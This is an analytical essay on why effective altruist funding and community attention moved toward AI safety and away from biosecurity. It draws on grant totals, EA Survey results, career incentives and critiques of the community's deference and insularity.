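Some organisations work on more than one cause, so the estimate for AI ranges from $28.2 million to $30.6 million, a range too narrow to change the result much.

The analyst had not studied the earlier rounds as closely, but had the impression that the fund once spread its money more widely, giving more to preventing nuclear war, surviving catastrophes of any kind and comparing causes. The analyst thought AI already received the largest share then, but not a majority. Some of the change also took place within the organisations the fund had supported, many of which had moved mainly or entirely into AI during the previous year or two.

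If the fund's growth in 2023 had followed the 2025 shares, AI would have gained $10 million to $21 million and biosecurity $1 million to $2 million. The real split was probably less lopsided, but biosecurity's share would have had to be far larger to replace much of the $30 million the Future Fund had given it in under four months.

Having other funders reduced the effect of FTX's collapse on AI safety but didn't remove it, and money still seemed short in 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund reported a shortfall of about $450,000 a month in September 2023, and two of the new bodies, which had little money to give, received 500 and 600 applications. A researcher in the field wrote that July that grantmakers used to complain of too few projects but now had too little money. Skoglund and Jona also thought the main EA funders would probably spend less on AI safety in 2023 than in 2022.

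Biosecurity funding depended on Open Philanthropy to recover, and the recovery took about three years. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity commitments did not pass the combined 2022 level of $50 million until 2025. By Coefficient Giving's own count, AI funding passed its 2022 level of $92 million in 2024, but by the narrower outside count it did not do so until 2025. Since then the largest funder has expanded both fields at about the same rate, so neither the collapse nor a slow recovery from it can explain AI's lead in 2026. At most, they made biosecurity start that expansion from a lower base.

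### Fortunes made in AI

The next large donors will probably owe their wealth to AI. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. A tenth of that each year would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Smith expects the two main channels for this money to be Coefficient Giving, which Anthropic's executives favour, and the new OpenAI Foundation.

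Nobody has published a forecast of how this money will divide between AI and biosecurity. The OpenAI Foundation's main areas include "AI resilience", which also interests Coefficient Giving, and the use of AI to prevent and treat disease. The disease work isn't the same as preparing for an engineered pandemic. Anthropic's donors will decide individually where to give, and Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving has "basically no idea" how much money they will bring.

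People who made their money at AI companies might start with AI safety, since they know the technology and often the researchers. Coefficient Giving can advise them, but they decide where their money goes. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* warned that such partners care about different causes, so its overall split between causes no longer reflects only what its leaders think best. If Anthropic's staff give mostly to AI, Coefficient Giving's ratio of AI to biosecurity funding could rise even if nobody there changes their views on pandemics.

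The same concentration of funding could favour biosecurity. If donors gave away a tenth of Ransohoff's figure each year, 1% of that giving would be $370 million a year, more than twice what Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity in 2026 by September. A few of Anthropic's early employees could provide that much if they decided, as Bankman-Fried once did, that pandemics deserved more money.

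## Community membership, careers and status

Longtermists might have moved towards AI even if the case for prioritizing it had never improved. People take up causes partly because of who joins and leaves, where the good jobs are, and whom they trust. A belief with social causes can still be true, but its popularity is then weaker evidence for it.

### Programmers and the Bay Area

A movement with many programmers might take a threat from software more seriously than a threat from viruses, and see more ways to help. The demographics part of the *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that most respondents had studied science, technology, engineering or maths, and that the most common subjects were computer science and maths. Neil Dullaghan's analysis of careers in the same survey found that software engineering was the most common skill. Of the respondents who listed their experience, 27% had at least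 three years in software engineering.

But software engineering was most common among respondents who didn't want a job at an EA organisation (35%). Respondents who had worked at one were most likely to have experience in management (31%) or operations (24%).

The membership also changed too little to explain a shift toward AI. Men, who rated AI higher than women did in 2019, made up 71% of respondents in 2020, 66% in 2022 and 69% in 2024. AI's rating rose throughout, even between 2020 and 2022, when the share of men fell.

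Ties to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI companies are based, explain even less of the members' ratings. In an early EA Survey, 62% of respondents there put AI at or near the top, compared with 44% elsewhere. But Bay Area respondents were only 3.7% of the sample, so leaving them out would have lowered the overall figure by less than one percentage point. The area's share of respondents did not grow after 2020 either. Rethink Priorities put it at 6.3% that year, and Elsey and Moss put it at 5.7% in *EA Survey 2024*. They also found that members in Britain gave AI a relatively higher priority than members in the United States.

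The Bay Area's influence may come more from a few powerful residents than from its number of members. A survey counts a grantmaker and a student equally, so it can't measure this influence.

### What predicts a high rating for AI

In the 2024 survey, people's self-reported engagement with EA was the best predictor of how they rated causes. Rethink Priorities' researchers used regressions to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with a rating when the others stayed the same. Besides engagement, the factors included age, gender, ethnicity, student status and year of joining.

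Highly engaged members rated AI higher than less engaged members did, but the two groups rated biosecurity about the same. In 2022, highly engaged members had rated both causes higher, according to survey data in the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Biosecurity therefore seems to have lost its extra support among highly engaged members within two years. They may have been copying the movement's leaders, or they may have been following AI progress more closely than other members were.

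Certain philosophical beliefs also go with a high rating for AI. Elsey and Moss gave the 2022 figures in *EA Survey*:

| Belief | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable supporting actions with a low probability of a large effect | 66% | 19% |
| Effects on the very long-term future matter most | 46% | 37% |
| Roughly risk-neutral, even if that makes having no impact more likely | 37% | 41% |
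| Most expected value lies in digital or other nonbiological minds | 27% | 43% |

People who held one of these beliefs tended to hold the others and to rate AI highly. The beliefs were much less strongly associated with support for biosecurity, and the 2024 survey found the same pattern. Someone can want to prevent a terrible pandemic without accepting any of these beliefs, which may be why so many members rate biosecurity highly. The value of digital minds gives longtermists a reason to care about AI that has no equivalent for biosecurity.

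These beliefs can't explain why AI rose and biosecurity fell after 2022, because they barely changed. On a five-point scale, average agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point between 2022 and 2024, and agreement about digital minds rose by about as much.

### Persuasion or selection?

These results compare different people at one moment, so they can't show why engaged members favour AI. Some members may have been persuaded by good arguments they heard in the community, while others may have adopted their friends' opinions. People who already favoured AI may also have found the community more congenial and become more involved, or people who disagreed may have left. If 40 of 100 members favour AI and a third of the other 60 leave, support for AI rises from 40% to 50% without anyone changing their mind.

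In the cause-preference part of Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, members of LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk had long been a major topic, had 2.5 times the odds of calling AI a top priority. People who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad cause. The survey does not show whether the coaches persuaded them or accepted applicants who already agreed. All the factors together explained only 2–15% of the variation in answers, so the data left out most of what leads members to favour different causes.

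*Have EA priorities changed over time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) matched 184 people who had taken both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Thirty-six of them had moved AI up to a top or near-top priority and seven had moved it down, a net gain of 29, compared with 14 for other work on the far future. Because the same people answered both surveys, changes in membership can't explain this shift. The result doesn't show whether arguments or peer pressure changed their minds, and it leaves out anyone who had quit. The surveys did not yet list biosecurity separately.

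Some members probably left EA because of its priorities. *Updates on community health survey results* covers a winter 2023–24 survey that asked members why they were dissatisfied with EA. Among those who gave a reason, 22% said the choice of causes was a very important one, and 16% said the same of too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. Satisfaction had also fallen after FTX collapsed, and *EA Survey 2022* notes that the least satisfied may have stopped answering surveys. About 40% fewer people took the 2024 survey than the 2022 one.

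Departures could have raised AI's rating relative to biosecurity's only if biosecurity's supporters left faster than AI's supporters. There is no sign of this among those who remained. In 2024, their plans to stay in the community hardly varied with how they rated either cause.

### Jobs, pay and prestige

In 2019, demand for jobs at EA organisations far exceeded supply. Dullaghan counted 207 respondents who worked at one and 607 who never had but had applied or planned to. Employers could therefore choose people who shared their priorities, and applicants had a reason to adopt those priorities. Current and former staff rated AI higher than other members did, but they also rated biosecurity higher. Dullaghan couldn't tell whether people with these views sought the jobs or whether people changed their views because they wanted the jobs.

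AI has since gained an advantage in pay and prestige. In his 2025 essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found EA, estimated that some employers would pay a new technical safety researcher around $1 million a year, including equity, for exciting, high-status work. He was comparing this with public campaigning, but few biosecurity jobs can pay close to that much. He added that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups at universities.

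The decline of general EA groups could hurt biosecurity even if nobody turned against the cause. These groups introduce students to several causes, so someone who came to hear about poverty might end up working on pandemics. An AI safety group has little reason to mention pandemics. On the EA Forum, Matt Reardon, who wants to revive in-person EA communities, remembers 2022 as a time of big groups at top universities. If biosecurity relied on those groups for recruits, it lost more from their decline than AI did, because AI safety has its own groups and fellowships. Secrecy about biological threats would make those recruits harder to replace.

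AI funding was already well ahead of biosecurity funding by 2020, before the boom that produced million-dollar job offers, so high pay can't explain AI's early lead. Pay better explains people's career choices after 2023.

### Why organisations narrowed

80,000 Hours gave shorter timelines as its reason for concentrating on AI. When ERA, a Cambridge research fellowship that had covered several existential risks, decided to prioritise AI, its staff instead cited its comparative strengths. These included local AI researchers who could act as mentors, partnerships with two AI research groups at the university, and an office shared with other AI safety projects. Staff also noted that four of the six former fellows in ERA's published success stories worked on AI safety. They thought early-career researchers could make a notable contribution more easily in AI than in established fields such as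 nuclear weapons or climate change, but said the other risks were still important.

Choosing by track record is a sensible way to run a fellowship, and it doesn't require anyone to think less of biosecurity. But four out of six is weak evidence of an advantage unless we know how many fellows were in each track. Choosing this way can also turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose a programme starts with half its places in AI and half in biosecurity, and each year divides the next places in proportion to how many of the latest graduates in each field found work. If AI graduates are 1.5 times as likely to find it, AI will have 77% of the places by the fourth year. The programme would get there through a series of reasonable decisions, without anyone asking whether the world needed three times as many people in AI as in biosecurity.

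### The complaint about lost breadth

Some members object that people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. One gave a lightly fictionalised account of a retreat, held by a former EA group that had changed its name, where nearly all the sessions were about AI, and biosecurity got "lip service." This critic thought community builders were copying the movement's most prestigious people, who now run think tanks and meet officials instead of debating which problems matter most. People who stop having that debate may forget why they chose AI and not notice if their reasons stop being good.

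The complaints continued in May 2026, when hbesceli worried in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* that EA had become more ideological and less interested in finding the truth. In another discussion, a commenter cited the history of Forethought, which once funded doctoral students from many fields to study global priorities and now studies the transition to superintelligent AI.

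MacAskill agreed that very few people were still trying to work out which new problems deserved attention. Some treated EA as a "legacy movement" that could fade away, while others wanted to return to global health and animal welfare. He proposed that EA instead help society through the arrival of AGI, including by working on the welfare of AI systems, the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power, and the governance of space. He thought these neglected areas would generally do more good than further technical AI safety work.

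MacAskill kept biological risk on his list of causes, but his plan would do little to restore its former prominence. He wanted about 30% or more of EA's teaching material to cover problems outside its established causes, among which he counted biosecurity. Most of the problems he wanted to add relate to AI.

### Deference and the critics

Most people cannot check every argument about AI and biology, so they rely on those who seem to know more. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how this works by examining career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They described the people involved as an "epistemic community" with shared ideas about what counts as knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings that the community relies heavily on trust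 and reputation, that its members risk coming to think alike, and that a small group has a large influence on policy.

The criticism is strongest where these activities overlap. A student may read a forecast on a forum, get career advice based on it, win a prize from people who believe it and then publish research that cites it. All of these steps may rest on the judgement of a few people, even though each looks like separate confirmation. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the news site Transformer, suggests that by building their own intellectual world outside universities, researchers worried about AI lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks.

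The EA Survey suggests that deference to outsiders is limited. In 2022, 46% of respondents rejected the idea that EA should defer to mainstream experts on most topics, and 23% accepted it. In 2024, people who rated AI highly were especially likely to reject it. The question didn't cover deference within the community, so they may be thinking for themselves or deferring to other members.

Deference can also favour biosecurity. Ajeya Cotra drew on Andrew Snyder-Beattie's view of the biological risk when she argued for moving people from AI to biosecurity.

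The philosopher David Thorstad criticises what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. When a critic says that a dramatic claim about the future is implausible and poorly supported, its defender answers that it surely deserves at least a small probability, which may be enough to make it a priority when the stakes are so high. Thorstad thinks that even the small probability needs extensive argument, and adds that almost all his readers have less confidence in many of these claims than he does. One reply is that people disagree about which claims are implausible, so the defender may not carry the whole burden of proof. Thorstad makes the same objection to claims about engineered pandemics. The gambit could therefore help explain why longtermists rank both AI and engineered pandemics so highly, but it doesn't explain why AI overtook biosecurity.

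### People outside the movement

Group dynamics inside EA can't easily explain why people outside it also began to take AI more seriously. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers, who gave much shorter timelines than before, and governments took up AI safety.

Critics can answer that some of these outsiders had ties to the AI safety community. According to a Princeton CITP description of Ahmed and colleagues' research, members of that community have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their ideas in the global debate. RAND's part in drafting Biden's order is an example. Such ties may explain some of what governments did, but they don't adequately explain a shift among thousands of researchers in the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

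Someone can become more worried about AI without ranking it above pandemics. AI researchers may also overestimate AI's importance because they have careers in it. Most of the public has no such stake. In a nationally representative survey, Rethink Priorities found that Americans were cautious about AI and wanted federal regulation, but thought other dangers, such as nuclear war, were more likely to cause human extinction. But the public has spent less time on the arguments, so its disagreement isn't strong evidence that longtermists are wrong.

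### Telling social causes from good reasons

A better test would use people who know the arguments but have no personal stake in whether AI ranks above biosecurity. If social pressure and careers caused the shift, these people's views should have changed much less than those of people with jobs in AI safety. Less engaged EA members roughly fit this description, since few of them work for the movement. Their ratings of AI also rose between 2020 and 2022, which suggests that careers were not the whole cause, though they read many of the same forums as people who work in AI safety.

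Some people changed their minds against their own interests. Alexander Berger came round to AI despite his background in global health, and Cotra advised leaving AI for biosecurity, even though this went against the prestige of her own field. Two cases can't settle the matter, but we would expect few like them if the explanation were purely social.

Surveys could separate the causes more directly by following the same people through a change of job. If members raise their rating of AI before they apply for work in it, their views probably led them to the job. If they raise it only after they are hired, the job or their new colleagues probably changed their views. To measure deference, researchers could ask people to estimate both risks before and after seeing the figures in Toby Ord's book. If the estimates vary widely beforehand and cluster around his afterwards, much of the apparent agreement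 about AI comes from that one book.
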